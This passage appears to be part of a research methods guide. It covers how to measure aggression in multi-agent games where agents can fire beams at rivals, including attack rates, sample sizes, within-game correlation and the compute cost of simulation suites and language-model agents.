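If a rival attacks first, the agent's next shot may be retaliation. Researchers should therefore record unprovoked attacks separately. They should also treat a rival's first strike as a competing event, because after it they can no longer observe when the agent would have attacked unprovoked. Using a scripted rival that never fires avoids the problem.

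Researchers should measure attack frequency as attacks per opportunity, where an opportunity is any step when the beam is ready and the rival is within range. An agent that fires 20 times in 40 opportunities is more aggressive than one that fires 20 times in 200. But an aggressive agent can also create opportunities by chasing its rival, so researchers should report the number of opportunities too.

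Researchers can test whether attacking was a good idea, which an attack rate does not show, by calculating the payoff lost by not attacking. This is the most an agent could earn with the beam minus the most it could earn without it. At γ = 0.99 in the apple example, an agent that holds back earns 8.1 fewer apples against a forgiving rival but 6.7 more against one that fights forever. An agent that attacks only the forgiving rival has weighed the consequences correctly, while one that attacks both is aggressive even when attacking lowers its payoff. Researchers should calculate the lost payoff at the agent's own γ, because an impatient agent may have good reason to leave even the forgiving rival alone.

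### How many games the experiment needs

Suppose one kind of agent attacks in 50% of games and another in 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no difference exists, the number of games per condition is roughly:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The formula gives 39 games per condition, so researchers should plan for at least 40. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more games, about 390 per condition to tell 50% from 60%.

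Detecting interactions also takes more games. Suppose patient agents with large networks attack in 80% of games, and the other three kinds of agent attack in 50%. Testing whether the effect of patience depends on network size would then take about 80 games for each kind, or 320 in total. With 18 kinds of agent and several versions of the game, some differences will appear by chance, so researchers should also choose their main comparisons in advance.

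These calculations count games because the steps within a game are not independent. An agent that fires at step 200 is likely to fire at step 201, and one hit can start a fight that lasts for hundreds of steps. If each game has m opportunities to attack, and the correlation between any two in the same game is ρ, the number of independent observations is roughly:

(games × m) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 40 games, 50 opportunities in each and a correlation of 0.2 between opportunities in the same game, the 2,000 opportunities provide only about as much information as 185 independent ones. Longer games would hardly help, because 40 games with this correlation can never provide more information than 200 independent opportunities.

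Even separate games may not be independent when agents learn by trial and error, because a network that happened to learn an aggressive habit during training will show it in every game it plays. Forty games with one network therefore provide little evidence about the effect of γ. Researchers need to train about 40 networks per condition, each from a different random start.

### What current test suites make practical

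Training that many networks used to be very slow. SocialJax runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor and can complete a billion steps of its simplest game, Coins, in under three hours. Guo and colleagues estimate that the same training would take about 150 or 1,300 hours with Melting Pot, an older suite, depending on the software used.

An experiment with two values of γ, two network sizes and 40 networks for each combination would train 160 networks. If each trained for 300 million steps, as in SocialJax's published settings for another of its games, the total would be 48 billion steps. At the speed SocialJax simulates Coins, that would take about six days on one processor, compared with 300 days at the faster Melting Pot speed. The harvesting games would take longer, because SocialJax simulates them at about a quarter of the speed of Coins.

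SocialJax does not include Gathering, but its harvesting games are similar. In one of them, agents can use a beam to guard a room full of apples. Researchers can change γ, which is 0.99 by default, in the settings. They would still have to add the control versions and record every shot, since the suite's standard measure for these games is the number of apples left. They would also have to run several random starts, since the published settings use only one.

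OpenSocialJax has a suitable attack action for testing language models. A hit sends a rival back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps, but earns the attacker nothing, so the only material benefit is less competition for apples. In one published log, a GPT-6 Sol agent had completed a plan to fire at a rival by step 10, and rivals had hit that agent three times by step 40. Guo and colleagues report rewards and how long the orchard lasted, but not attack rates or the time of the first attack. Researchers could calculate both from logs like this one.

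The number of language model calls limits how many games researchers can run. One OpenSocialJax episode has five agents and five trials of up to 400 steps, so it can require 10,000 calls. Forty episodes per condition would take up to 400,000 calls, which helps explain why the published comparison used only three episodes per model in each game. The five trials cannot count as separate games, because agents carry their notes from one trial to the next.

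GT-HarmBench takes much less compute because each scenario has only one decision per player. It is useful for testing wording and option order, but a single round cannot show when an agent attacks or whether it plans for retaliation. The separate planner also takes little compute, so researchers could test all 18 planning agents first, then use language models only in the versions of the game where patience and depth lead to different predictions.
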